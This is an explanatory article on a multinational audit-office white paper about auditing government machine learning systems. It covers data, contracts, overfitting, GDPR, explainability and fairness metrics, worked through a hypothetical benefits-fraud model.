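# Auditing machine learning algorithms: the supreme audit institutions' white paper for public auditors

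## What the white paper is, who wrote it and when an auditor would use it

*Auditing machine learning algorithms: a white paper for public auditors* is a guide to auditing the machine learning systems that governments use. The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published it in autumn 2020, along with an Excel file that auditors can use to build a questionnaire. The offices have revised it since, and Brazil's audit office has joined them as a co-author.

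Offices like these are called supreme audit institutions (SAIs). An SAI examines how a government spends public money and what it gets in return, usually for parliament and independently of the ministries it examines. The National Audit Office of Finland says the law gives it the task of auditing the "legality and appropriateness" of central government's financial management, and compliance with the state budget. Much of an SAI's output is opinions on accounts. The UK National Audit Office's *Transparency Report 2025-26* (2026) lists 413 audit certifications and 61 reports on value for money, investigations and lessons learned.

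Jan Roar Beckstrøm, chief data scientist at Norway's audit office, summarized the white paper for an auditors' journal in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. He expects supreme audit institutions (SAIs) to examine machine learning systems in special performance or compliance audits, including some IT audit work because the models are part of larger computer systems.

Suppose a benefits agency can check only a fraction of its claimants for fraud each month and wants a computer to choose which ones. A performance auditor would assess whether the system is effective and efficient, for example by testing whether the computer's list turns up more fraud than the caseworkers' own picks for the same number of checks. A compliance auditor would assess the agency against the law, including whether it may use these data for this purpose and whether it treats claimants equally. An IT auditor would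 examine the underlying systems, including who can log in, who may change the code, and whether anyone keeps logs and backups.

### Why a learned rule is harder to audit than a written one

The agency could write its rule down, for example "Check anyone who has changed bank account twice in a year and reports no income". An auditor can read such a rule, check it against the law and apply it by hand to see whom it would select. SAIs are used to rules like this. Daniel Lambauer, a former executive director who described the project for the National Audit Office, classes the model that determined British A-level results in summer 2020 as a traditional algorithm of this kind. An auditor can usually see how such an algorithm works, even if people object fiercely to what it does.

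A machine learning model is a program whose decision rule comes from data. Suppose the agency holds 10,000 old claims (the numbers are invented) that its investigators have already checked and marked "fraud" or "no fraud". Developers run a learning program on 8,000 of them, the training data, to find the combination of income, address history, household size and other factors that best separates the two groups. They use the other 2,000, the test data, to measure how well the finished model works on claims that were not used in training. This is called supervised learning because the training cases have known answers. An unsupervised model is trained without answers and only sorts similar claims into groups.

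Keeping the training and test claims separate helps developers detect overfitting, which occurs when a model learns quirks of the old files that do not carry over to new ones. Such a model might classify 95% of the training claims correctly but only 70% of the test claims. Developers who train and test on the same claims would see only the 95%. Beckstrøm warns that this inflates the reported performance, which then drops when the model is used on live cases.

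Auditors face a deeper difficulty than measurement, because nobody wrote the rules a machine learning model follows. Lambauer observes that an outsider cannot always be certain what a machine will learn, and that much of the field's progress has come from models whose rules are hard to understand or examine. Models vary widely in explainability, the degree to which people can understand how a model's inputs lead to its output. Beckstrøm uses a benefit decision as an example in the slides of a talk, *Risikoer ved maskinlæringsalgoritmer* ("Risks of machine learning algorithms"). He says that with a "black box" method such as CatBoost, a widely used learning program, it is impossible to know for certain why a particular person did or did not get the benefit. With logistic regression, an older statistical method, an analyst can see how much each variable counted for that person.

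The *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, from Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, describes counterfactual explanation, which works even on black-box models. An analyst looks for the smallest change in a person's data that would reverse the model's result. If a claimant would have stayed off the fraud list with one fewer change of address, that is at least part of a reason. But it applies only to that claimant and doesn't give the auditor a general rule to compare with the statute.

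Group fairness is a family of measures that compare a model's selections or errors between groups, such as how many women and how many men it wrongly sends to a fraud check. Drift is a change in a model's performance after deployment, as new cases grow less like the training data. A new benefit rule or a recession could cause it.

The fraud example resembles a real case. In the 2021 article *Auditores de algoritmos*, Benítez Palma, a former member of Andalusia's audit chamber, recounts how the Dutch government resigned after an anti-fraud algorithm wrongly classed thousands of families of immigrant origin as cheats and they had to repay their benefits.

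### How five audit offices came to write it

SAIs had looked at algorithms before 2020. Benítez Palma cites a 2017 report in which France's Cour des comptes examined the platform that allocated school-leavers to university courses and found its workings opaque and contrary to the education code. But auditors lacked a shared method, especially for systems that learn. Beckstrøm says his office teamed up with data scientists from the other four SAIs because guidance was scarce.

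The audit offices drew on their past audits of ordinary software projects and IT procedures, their pilot projects and audits on machine learning and AI, and the scientific literature. Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, lists these sources in its notice *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* and describes the white paper as the first internationally agreed one of its kind.

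Soon after publication, Lambauer wrote that the British office was not coming across many machine learning models in government decision-making, though he expected to see more. The auditors therefore had little direct experience to draw on for the white paper, so they sensibly relied on what they knew well, how government IT projects go wrong. The risks they list are the judgement of experienced people, and nobody had counted how often each one occurs.

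### The risks it names

Lambauer's account of the main problem areas begins with developers, who tend to optimise a numeric score and neglect requirements it leaves out, chiefly legal compliance, transparency and fairness. In the benefits agency, for example, two models might each choose 400 of the 2,000 test claims for checking. The first, a black box, finds 130 frauds, and the second, a logistic regression, finds 124. Developers told only to find as much fraud as possible will pick the first. The agency gains six extra hits but loses most of its ability to tell a claimant why she is under investigation, and quite possibly no one decided that this trade-off was worth making.

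The product owner should have decided this. That is the official in the auditee (the public body under audit) who is responsible for what the system does in the service. Product owners and developers are almost always different people, Lambauer notes, and the owners may fail to tell the developers what they need. The resulting model can raise costs and slow routine work. For example, if nobody tells the developers that the agency's staff can check 400 claims a month, they may well deliver a ranked list of 3,000 names without reasons, and caseworkers will spend their days opening files to find out why each name is on the list.

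Public bodies can also come to depend on suppliers. They often lack the money or skills to build models themselves, so they buy them, and may end up with a system they do not know how to maintain or keep within the law. Beckstrøm's question, which any auditor could ask, is whether there is a lasting arrangement for looking after the model once the consultants leave.

The remaining risk concerns personal data, which a model about benefits, health or tax can hardly avoid. Lambauer thinks the law has grown stronger. He complains mainly about public bodies that have not settled who is accountable for personal data in a machine learning model, and so can break the rules without noticing. The temptation to use too much data is strong because developers generally want more, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits an agency to the personal information it needs for the purpose.

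Most of these four problems concern management rather than mathematics, and an auditor could uncover three of them with interviews and project documents. For the first, an auditor who suspects unequal treatment despite a good score will eventually have to look at the numbers.

### The catalogue, the helper tool and the people who use them

The core of the white paper is its audit catalogue, which describes what can go wrong at each stage of a system's life, what an auditor might ask about it, and how to test the answer. Beckstrøm's summary covers project management and governance, then data, then model development, roughly the order in which an agency would encounter the problems.

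The audit helper tool is an Excel file issued with the white paper. No audit needs every question in it, and the Bundesrechnungshof describes the tool as a way to create individual questionnaires that auditors can adapt as the audit proceeds. For the benefits agency, an auditor might start from the risk that the model performs worse than its reported results suggest, and select the questions on how the developers chose and separated their training and test data. The auditor would note that the evidence is the project documentation and perhaps the data files, then put the questions to the developers. If the agency had bought the model, the auditor would put the same questions to the supplier and also ask what the contract obliges the supplier to disclose.

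Much therefore depends on whom the auditor interviews. The product owner can explain what the system is for, the developers how they built it, and the caseworkers whether anyone follows its advice, and their accounts may differ. Riksrevisjonen based a set of audit questions partly on the white paper, and uses them to check whether the owner, the developer and the user share one clearly formulated purpose. The auditor has to hear from all three to establish that. The auditor also needs to ask whoever is legally responsible for personal data about its use, and the system's administrators about access rights and logs.

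Descriptions of the white paper differ on how much an auditor needs to know. According to the overview on the AI Standards Hub, a British online library of AI standards and guidance, the white paper is for auditors with some knowledge of quantitative methods and does not assume expert knowledge of models. Beckstrøm's slides describe it as a guide by auditors for auditors, mostly non-technical. Lambauer expects more of auditors, including a good grasp of the principles of machine learning, an understanding of common coding languages and of how developers implement models, and the ability to use suitable software. Lambauer also expects a basic knowledge of cloud services, because machine learning needs so much computing power that agencies usually rent it.

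Few people who have spent a career auditing ministries will have all of that, so these descriptions probably refer to a team. A performance auditor can examine purpose, contracts and responsibilities, while a data scientist re-runs the model to check the agency's figures. Beckstrøm reserves reproducibility tests for an auditor with sufficient knowledge of AI and machine learning. An SAI without such a person could still use much of the catalogue, but it would have to take the agency's performance figures on trust.

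The white paper is the right tool for auditing a system that has learned its rule from data. If people wrote the rule, or the system combines written and learned rules, an auditor may do better with the Netherlands Court of Audit's 2021 audit framework for algorithms. Riksrevisjonen points out that this framework also covers simpler systems. The white paper is also useful to public bodies that run machine learning, and Lambauer recommended the catalogue to them as "fair warning" of what auditors would look for.

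### The editions

Benítez Palma dates the first edition to 14 October 2020, but the AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020) gives 24 November. Among the audit offices, Riksrevisjonen gives only the year, and the British and German offices' descriptions give no date. The white paper is on a website that the Norwegian office maintains, so the later date may be that of an early correction to the online text, but this is a guess. Riksrevisjonen also records a 2023 update, still under the names of the original five offices.

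The current version looks rather different. The National Audit Office now presents a "practical AI auditing catalogue and helper tool", produced with the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. Its page is undated, but the tool probably came out around May 2026. It appears directly after the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI*, a guide for audit committees from that month, in a list of publications headed by the office's *Managing digital identity*.

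Brazil's federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União, was interested in machine learning before Brazil's name appeared on the white paper's cover. In 2021 it surveyed the use of machine learning in the federal administration and sent a questionnaire to 293 organisations. The court set out to answer six questions, including which methods its audit teams could use to inspect such systems.

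Apart from the sixth author, the most visible change is in the headings. The new catalogue covers governance and accountability, data quality and management, model development, evaluation before deployment, change control, and live operation with monitoring. The last three concern what happens after developers have built the model. Riksrevisjonen was already asking about monitoring and code changes in the questions it drew from the white paper and the Dutch framework. Giving these topics their own headings seems right because a model can drift.

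The intended reader has also shifted. In 2020 the offices wrote for auditors, and Lambauer mentioned public bodies as a further audience. The British office now addresses those bodies directly and says the catalogue should help them understand the risks they have to manage, build assurance into a project from the start and "avoid surprises at audit". Descriptions of the helper tool have shifted in the same direction. The German office described it in terms of questionnaires, whereas the British office emphasises collecting evidence and the controls that auditors should expect to find. An agency that is about to buy a fraud model could work through the tool before signing the contract, when a missing requirement is still easy to add.

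## Auditing the project, the supplier and the data

Beckstrøm writes that auditing the development of an AI system has a lot in common with any project audit, and he suggests asking whether the agency has a clear goal. His summary contains only a few of the white paper's questions. Riksrevisjonen used a list of several dozen questions in its 2024 audit but did not mark which came from the white paper and which from the Dutch framework, so a question that appears only in that list may have come from either.

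In *AI Auditing*, Brand, Hoffmann and colleagues, one of whom works at Brazil's audit court, describe an audit method they developed for INTOSAI, the international organisation of SAIs. Under their method, the auditor first collects the technical documentation, the risk management plan and any formal assessment of whether the system meets legal requirements. The auditor then questions the auditee, with input from its lawyers, data scientists and risk managers.

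### Purpose, ownership and cost

A good goal for the benefits agency might be: "Investigators now find 100 frauds in 400 checks a month, and with the system they should find 120 by next December." "Use AI to reduce fraud" would be a poor goal, because almost any result would meet it. The auditor looks for the goal in the business case and checks that someone wrote it down before the first results came in.

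Two Norwegian questions go further by covering whether the agency has agreed quality and performance objectives for the algorithm, and whether it has translated the algorithm's purpose into practical features of the model and the data. This translation can easily go wrong. For example, if the agency wants to recover money but the developers train the model to find as many frauds as possible, a €50 fraud counts as much as a €20,000 one.

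The Norwegian auditors check ownership by asking whether the agency has defined roles, responsibilities and powers, and whether people apply them in practice. An organisation chart shows only how they are defined. To find out whether people apply them, the auditor could pick a real decision, such as the last change to the score above which a claim goes to an investigator, and ask the product owner, the developers and the caseworkers separately who made it. If the product owner heard about the change only afterwards, the developers control the system in practice.

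A performance auditor has to ask whether the benefits justified the cost, although neither Beckstrøm's summary nor the Norwegian list includes that question. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, the National Audit Office post in which Lambauer introduced the white paper, explains that the answer may be weak because development can be expensive and the benefits are hard to state in advance when it is uncertain what a machine will learn.

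The auditor should therefore ask for a second calculation based on actual results. Suppose the system finds 24 more frauds a month than the investigators found alone, and the agency recovers €1,500 from each, or €432,000 a year. After paying €200,000 for a licence and €100,000 for a data scientist, the agency gains €132,000. But if the business case left out €150,000 a year for outside maintenance, the agency is losing €18,000.

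Claims about saved staff time deserve more suspicion. According to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*, the UK's National Audit Office warns organisations not to assume that productivity gains will become organisation-wide savings. If a system saves 60 caseworkers 20 minutes a day each, it frees 20 hours a day, but the agency benefits only if it cuts posts or uses those hours for other useful work.

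Someone also has to maintain the model after the consultants leave. Beckstrøm wants ample documentation and people in the agency who understand the model. The documentation should preferably include well-commented code, records of the hardware and software, and an explanation of how the agency will maintain the model once it is in use. Riksrevisjonen looks for planned time and resources for monitoring, maintenance and retraining, because it considers testing and maintenance riskier for AI than for traditional software. An auditor could test this by asking the agency's staff to rebuild the current model from the documentation without the consultants' help. If they cannot, the agency still depends on the consultants and probably has to accept their prices.

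### What the contract should contain

The detailed questions about suppliers appear only in the Norwegian list. Riksrevisjonen asks whether the agency has enough documentation of the supplier's data sources to judge whether they suit its own data and use. A fraud model trained on another country's housing benefit claims may be of little use for detecting sickness benefit fraud. The auditor also asks which performance figures the supplier has provided. If consultants do part of the work, the agency should have documented arrangements for handing over the product and the related knowledge.

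The contract should also require the supplier to provide frequent updates after delivery and to tell the agency promptly about security or performance problems. If the supplier manages logging, backups, access or changes to the system, the contract should cover each of them. When a claimant appeals in June against a check the agency made in January, for example, the agency needs logs showing which version of the model scored the claim and on what data, and the supplier may be the only one that has them. Either support should last for the system's expected lifetime, or the agency should have looked into alternatives in case it ends.

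A contract can contain all of this and still be of little use if nobody enforces it. The auditor might pick one claim from January and ask the agency to get that claim's log entry from the supplier.

The Norwegian list has no question about the auditor's right to test a purchased system, which seems to be a gap. Depending on the country, an SAI's powers over a ministry may not extend to a private company, so it would help for the agency to include that right in the contract.

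### Tests that become impossible

The tests an auditor can run depend on what they can access. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues examine four types of information an auditor could have and ask, for instance, what someone can deduce from a system's training data. In a government audit, access depends mostly on who built the model and who runs it. The hardest case is a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) that an outside company runs on its own computers.

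| Test | Model the agency built | Model the agency bought | Language model run by an outside company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace training records to their source | Yes | Only if the supplier opens its data | Almost never |
| Look for cases that are in both the training and the test data | Yes | Only if the supplier hands over both files | Almost never |
| Retrain the model and compare the results | Yes | Only with the supplier's code and data | No |
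| Run new cases with known answers | Yes | Yes, if the contract allows it | Yes, for the version now in service |
| Change one fact in a case and see whether the result changes | Yes | Yes, if the contract allows it | Yes, but with repeated runs, because answers can vary |

The agency often cannot fill the gaps because it never received the information either. Brauneis and Goodman analysed records requests to 42 American public agencies and found that governments consistently lacked basic facts about their systems, such as the training data or the inputs behind a decision (cited in Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Disclosure or Marketing*).

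The auditor can still learn a lot by testing a bought model on new cases. If the agency has 2,000 checked claims that the supplier has never seen, the auditor can run them through the model and count how many of the frauds it finds. The result shows how well the model works in this agency, but not why it makes its mistakes.

Auditing a language model takes more care. Its developer may have trained it on published test questions, so the auditor should write new ones. The developer may also replace the model soon after the audit, and the results would then no longer apply to the version in use.

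Brand and colleagues conclude that language models require a different audit method, which concentrates on the application built on top of the model. Suppose the benefits agency used a language model to summarise claimants' letters. Without seeing any of the training data, the auditor could have caseworkers list the important facts in 200 letters and then count the summaries that left out at least one. If 12 did, the error rate would be 6%, and the product owner would have to say whether the agency can accept that.

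The National Audit Office does not mention bought systems or language models in its description of the white paper's current edition, so the description gives no sign of a separate method for them. Some of the new headings still help, because an agency can evaluate a system before deployment, control changes and monitor live results even if it did not build the model. The headings on data quality and model development are much harder to apply in that case.

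### How far to trust the supplier's documents

Where testing is impossible, the auditor has only the supplier's paperwork. Kuehnert and colleagues give good reason to be wary of it. They studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for vendors from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments. Two researchers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale for how much they disclosed.

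Vendors did best at describing their product's purpose, for which 16 of the 39 forms got the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Performance results were missing from 21 forms, many of them presumably the same ones, and 18 of those 21 referred to a metric without giving a number. The figures vendors did supply were often hard to use. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and another answered the question about performance with the time its customers saved on writing reports. None of the evaluations used a publicly available dataset.

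The researchers also interviewed 19 vendors and public officials. Vendors often saw the form as a chance to stand out from competitors, but legal risk and competition discouraged them from disclosing more. The coalition makes completed forms public and searchable, which probably gives vendors more incentive to use them as advertising.

An SAI might do better, since it can ask for documents in confidence and the government is already paying for the system. The sample is also small and comes from vendors to American local governments. But the researchers scored how much vendors disclosed and did not check whether it was true, so even a form with top marks could be wrong.

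On this evidence, supplier documents can establish what a product is for, but an auditor should not rely on them to judge its accuracy or bias. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using them as a starting point for further questions. One vendor, for example, wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. An auditor would want to know who reviews the cases, how many they review per hour and how often they overrule the system.

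### Where the data came from and whom they describe

The Norwegian auditors ask whether the agency has documented its data sources, its criteria for selecting data and its legal basis for collecting the data. With good documentation, an auditor can pick 100 training records and trace each one back to a case file. If the developers got the data in a spreadsheet emailed by a colleague who has since left, nobody can trace the records or tell which cases that colleague removed.

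*Data Auditing*, by ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, distinguishes errors of representation, where the data do not cover the population well, from errors of measurement, where they do not measure what they should. The benefits agency's data probably have both kinds of error.

The model was trained on 10,000 old claims that investigators chose to check. If 3,000 of them come from a district with 10% of the claimants, the model learns a lot about people whom investigators already suspected and little about everyone else. Riksrevisjonen notes that models tend to work less well for groups with too few cases in the training data. An auditor can look for such imbalances by comparing the training data with the full list of claimants by district, age and household type. The best fix would be to check a random sample of all claims, though investigators may well resent the time it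 takes.

Beckstrøm's slides illustrate measurement error with an American health care algorithm that used the cost of people's care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money went to Black patients than to white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm wrongly rated the Black patients as healthier. Fraud data can have the same flaw, because "fraud" may mean a conviction, an honest mistake that the claimant repaid or only an investigator's opinion. The auditor could read 50 cases marked "fraud". If 15 of them are honest mistakes, roughly 30% of the cases the model learned to classify as fraud are not fraud.

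### How testing on training data inflates the score

A crude model might memorise ten old claims, five of them fraudulent, and flag a claim only if its postcode, income and household size exactly match one of the five known frauds. It would score 100% on those ten claims, assuming no honest claim has the same details as a fraud. If it is then given ten new claims, again with five frauds, and none exactly matches a known fraud, it passes all ten. It is right about the five honest claims, so it scores 50%, but it finds no fraud. Developers who tested it only on the original ten claims would report 100% accuracy.

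In real cases, the training and test data usually overlap only in part. If a person renews a claim every year, one year's claim can end up in the training data and the next year's nearly identical claim in the test data. The overfitted model in the earlier example is right about 95% of claims like those it has seen and 70% of new ones. If 500 of the 2,000 test claims are near-copies of training claims, the model gets 475 of those right and 1,050 of the other 1,500. The developers will report 76% accuracy, but the model will be right about only 70% of claims from new claimants.

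Riksrevisjonen asks how the developers selected their data and whether they kept the training, validation and test data apart. Developers use validation data to choose between versions of a model. If they use the test data for this instead, and keep the best-scoring of 50 versions, some of that score is luck.

An auditor who has both the training and test files can match them on personal identity numbers, remove the duplicates and recalculate the score. An auditor without the files can still ask how the developers split the data. If many people have several claims, the developers should have kept each person's claims together rather than splitting the claims at random.

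The Norwegian list also includes a question on whether there are enough data to split into separate sets. Even a test set of 2,000 claims might include only 40 from single fathers, four of them fraudulent. One missed fraud would change the detection rate for that group by 25 percentage points.

### Personal data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Its *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024) points out that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the processing of personal data, not particular technologies. An agency therefore cannot escape the rules by buying its model. The checklist also divides the life of a machine learning system into three stages and treats them as independent for the purposes of data processing. This matters for the legal basis because the law may clearly allow an agency to use income data to decide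 a claim, while it remains doubtful whether the agency may train a fraud model on the same data.

The Norwegian auditors ask whether the agency has documented a legal basis and whether the use fits the purpose for which it collected the data. They also ask who the controller is (the body that decides why and how to use the data), who processes the data on its behalf, and how long the agency keeps the data. A good answer cites a specific provision and lists the data it covers. A general reference to the agency's duty to prevent fraud is weaker, though the reason may be unclear law rather than carelessness. Riksrevisjonen's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government*, the main report of the same audit, describes a strong need to clarify legal questions about AI.

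Auditors can test data minimisation. PANELFIT's *Auditing AI tools*, part of a set of European data protection guidelines, includes a check on how much personal data the developers need at each stage. Suppose the fraud model uses 60 variables and finds 124 frauds in 400 checks. The developers then remove 25 variables, including how many past phone numbers the claimant has, and the model finds 123 frauds in 400 checks. The agency would have trouble arguing that it needs those 25 variables.

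The auditor should also ask for the data protection impact assessment, in which an agency sets out what it plans to do with the data, why this is necessary and how it will limit the risks to people. The GDPR requires one before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The auditor can compare the assessment with the code. If the assessment covers 35 variables and the code uses 60, the agency has not assessed the system it is actually using.

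Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Beckstrøm jokes in his slides that a "person in the loop" may add little. In his example, the computer suggests "no", prompts the caseworker to say whether to follow the suggestion, and displays a reminder that it is 16:32 and there are 15 more decisions to make that day. Riksrevisjonen asks whether people can demand human intervention and contest the result.

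Data minimisation can also hinder a fairness test. To check whether the model wrongly flags people of immigrant origin more often than others, the auditor has to know who they are, and an agency that has properly avoided collecting this information cannot make the comparison. Leaving origin out of the model doesn't guarantee fairness, because other variables can act as proxies for it. Riksrevisjonen gives the example of vocational education, which is related to gender.

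The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* defines data minimisation in an audit as sharing only the data necessary for the audit's purpose. By that definition, a test for unequal treatment may use a person's origin even if the model may not. The agency could keep origin in a separate file, link it to the model's results for the test alone and then delete the link. It would still need a legal basis, which is easier to establish for age and sex than for ethnicity, religion and health, where the GDPR is especially strict.

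The institute also examined differential privacy, which often means adding a little random noise to published figures so that nobody can pick out an individual. Suppose the model wrongly flags 400 of 4,000 honest claimants in the majority (10%) and 6 of 40 in a minority (15%). If noise can shift each count by up to three, the majority's rate stays at about 10%, but the minority's could come out anywhere from 7.5% to 22.5%. The auditor could no longer tell which group the model treats worse. For small groups, it is probably better to run the test on the real data inside the agency's secure systems and take away only the result.

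## Auditing the model: performance, explainability, fairness and live operation

Once the auditor trusts the data, they can test the model. With documents alone, an auditor can find out which tests the developers ran and why they made their choices, but can't check the results. If the agency also supplies a file with the group, prediction and true outcome for each test claim, the auditor can recalculate every performance and fairness figure without seeing the model. An auditor who has the model can also retrain it, change its inputs and try alternatives.

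Suppose the benefits agency tests a black-box fraud model on 2,000 new claims, all of which investigators have checked. Half come from group A and half from group B, which could be men and women or any other groups that equality law protects. Group A has 200 fraudulent claims and group B has 100. In both groups the model catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. It flags 410 claims in total, of which 240 are fraudulent.

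### Rebuilding the model

The auditor first has to establish that the agency's figures come from the model it uses. The simplest check is to run the stored model on the same 2,000 claims, which should produce the same 410 flags. A stricter check is to retrain the model from the original code and data. Training often involves random numbers, so the results might differ slightly, with 405 people flagged and 236 of those flags correct. If only 190 are correct, either the documentation is incomplete or the agency's figures come from another version of the model.

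A doctoral project in Munich suggests that testing reproducibility can take a lot of work, although Beckstrøm considers it easy with good documentation. In *Auditing Framework of ML Models Applied in Medicine*, Schwarz (2025) used the first three steps of the white paper's audit process to rebuild a published model that detects the early onset of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developers had published their code and instructions, but Schwarz still had to change the code to make it run, obtain access to four intensive care datasets and get help from colleagues to set up a server. The results differed from the published ones, and Schwarz had to ask the developers for their original output to look for the cause.

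Few government models come with public code, so an SAI should expect at least as much trouble. Schwarz also recorded every step and every departure from the instructions. An auditor should do the same, because the agency will want to know whether it or the auditor caused a discrepancy.

### Choosing a performance metric

The fraud model is right about 1,770 of the 2,000 claims, so its accuracy is 88.5%. This is less impressive when the auditor compares it with the accuracy of flagging nobody. Since 1,700 of the claimants are honest, a program that passed every claim would be 85% accurate but find no fraud.

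A useful model can even have lower accuracy than a useless one. Like most such models, this one gives each claim a score and flags those above a threshold. If the agency lowered the threshold, the model might catch 270 of the frauds (90%) and wrongly flag 20% of the honest claimants. Its accuracy would then fall to 81.5%, lower than if it flagged nobody.

The auditor should therefore look at how many frauds the model catches, how many of its flags are correct and what consequences its mistakes have. The lower threshold catches 30 more frauds but requires 200 more checks. If the agency recovers €1,500 per fraud, as in the earlier example, the extra checks bring in €45,000 and are worthwhile only if each costs less than €225. This calculation leaves out the effect on another 170 honest people, who may have to wait for their money while someone investigates them.

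Riksrevisjonen asks whether arguments and evidence support the developers' choice of hyper-parameters, the settings they fix before training. The same question applies to the threshold, because if the developers left it at their software's default, nobody has weighed missed frauds against needless investigations.

### Comparing it with something simpler

Beckstrøm suggests training and testing other models to verify the agency's choice. For a fair comparison on the 2,000 claims, each method should pick 410 people. Random selection would find about 62 frauds. Suppose the caseworkers find 150, a logistic regression 231 and the black box 240.

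The logistic regression achieves nine tenths of the black box's improvement over the caseworkers. The black box catches nine more frauds, worth €13,500, and a gap that small could disappear on another 2,000 claims. An agency that compared its model only with the caseworkers would not find this out. If the developers did not compare the black box with a simpler model, an auditor who has the training data can train the logistic regression without access to the black box.

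### What explanations can show

The best argument for the simpler model is that its explanation is exact. In a basic logistic regression, each change of address has the same fixed weight for every claimant, so an auditor can compare the whole rule with the law. Mistakes are also easier to spot. For example, someone will probably question a model that treats a missing income record as a sign of honesty.

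Defenders of complex models can reply that fraud often shows up in combinations of facts. Three addresses in a year may be normal for a student and odd for a pensioner, and a logistic regression misses the difference unless the developers add the combination by hand. A regression with 60 overlapping variables is also hard to interpret. On this view, the agency should use the model that finds the most fraud and explain its results afterwards with a separate program.

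One such program is SHAP, which measures how much each input contributes to a prediction, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *fairness approach*, an online catalogue of techniques. Suppose an honest woman in group B gets a score of 0.62, when the average is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.50. SHAP might add 0.27 for her three changes of address, 0.18 for irregular income and 0.07 for household size, and subtract 0.05 for her long record of correct claims. These contributions add up to 0.47, the difference between her score and the average.

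The auditor now knows what pushed her score up, and may discover that the model relies on a variable it should not use. But the explanation gives no evidence that moving house has anything to do with fraud, and in her case it doesn't. If two inputs overlap, such as changes of address and changes of landlord, SHAP may split the credit between them so that neither looks important.

LIME, another common tool, makes small changes to a case, records how the black box's output changes and fits a simple model to the results, though that model may fit badly. ISACA's *The Machine Learning Audit* describes such tools as providing only an interpretation of the model's weights. An auditor with access to the model can check an explanation by removing one change of address from the woman's file and rerunning the model. If her score hardly changes, the explanation is misleading.

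The EU's AI Act doesn't settle how much explanation is enough. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the Act makes explainability a key principle but prescribes no specific rules or techniques for achieving it in an audit. National administrative law may be more helpful. Riksrevisjonen notes that Norwegian agencies must give grounds for individual decisions, including the relevant rules and the facts they relied on. A list of SHAP values contains no legal rule, so it would probably not be enough to justify refusing a benefit. Choosing whom to check may require less explanation, depending on whether the law treats the selection as a decision.

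Verma and colleagues also separate explainability from auditability, which is whether a system can be independently evaluated. An auditor can measure how often a black box is wrong without knowing why. But if a system affects people's income, the agency should have to show that the black box is clearly better than a model it can explain, and nine frauds in 2,000 claims would be hard to defend.

### Measuring fairness

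According to Beckstrøm's summary, the white paper calls for group fairness, which has several mathematical definitions. In the formulas below, TP (true positives) is the number of frauds the model flags, FN (false negatives) the number of frauds it misses, FP (false positives) the number of honest people it flags, and TN (true negatives) the number of honest people it does not flag.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
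|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of all people flagged | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 240 / 1,000 = 24% | 170 / 1,000 = 17% |
| True positive rate: share of frauds caught | TP / (TP + FN) | 160 / 200 = 80% | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False positive rate: share of honest people flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 80 / 800 = 10% | 90 / 900 = 10% |
| Precision: share of flags that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 160 / 240 = 67% | 80 / 170 = 47% |

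Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, equalised odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates, and predictive parity requires equal precision. Of these, the fraud model satisfies only equalised odds. A claimant in group A could complain that the agency investigates her group more often, and one in group B that more than half of the flags in his group are wrong.

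Better programming won't remove the conflict, because it comes from the different fraud rates. If p is the share of frauds in a group, then:

selection rate = true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

For group A this gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24, and for group B 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17. If both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates can match only if p is also the same or the model flags frauds and honest people equally often, which would make it useless. Precision is the first term of the sum divided by the total, so it also changes with p unless the model never flags an honest person or never catches a fraud.

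The agency could equalise the selection rates by flagging 205 people in each group. Suppose it drops the 35 lowest-scoring flags in group A, 15 of which are frauds, and adds the next 35 people in group B, five of whom are frauds. The model now finds 230 frauds instead of 240. It wrongly flags 7.5% of honest people in A and 13.3% in B, so honest people in group B have a new reason to complain. The agency also now uses a different threshold for each group, which may itself be direct discrimination.

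It could instead raise the threshold in group B until 67% of the flags there are correct, perhaps by flagging 90 people, 60 of whom committed fraud. The model would then catch 80% of the frauds in A but only 60% in B, and an honest person in A would be three times as likely to be investigated as one in B.

### Which standard applies

Erdelyi, Docherty and Grace (2024) argue that no single common measure of fairness is sufficient and that regulators need criteria for choosing one to suit the context. The agency should have chosen a measure before it saw the results, and given its reasons, rather than leaving the choice to the auditor. If it didn't, the auditor should report that as a finding. Either way, the auditor should calculate all the measures and compare the results with the law.

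EU law on indirect discrimination starts from a practice's effect on a group. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites a Spanish pensions case in which the EU's Court of Justice found that treating part-time workers differently was indirect discrimination, since more than 80% of them were women. A practice with such an effect can still be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

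For the fraud model, the auditor would therefore begin with the selection rates of 24% and 17%. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, so the argument would mostly be about necessity, especially whether another model could find nearly as much fraud with a smaller gap. The equal error rates support the agency's case but don't settle it. National law may be stricter. Riksrevisjonen notes, for example, that Norwegian public bodies may not treat people differently without justification, even on grounds the equality act doesn't list.

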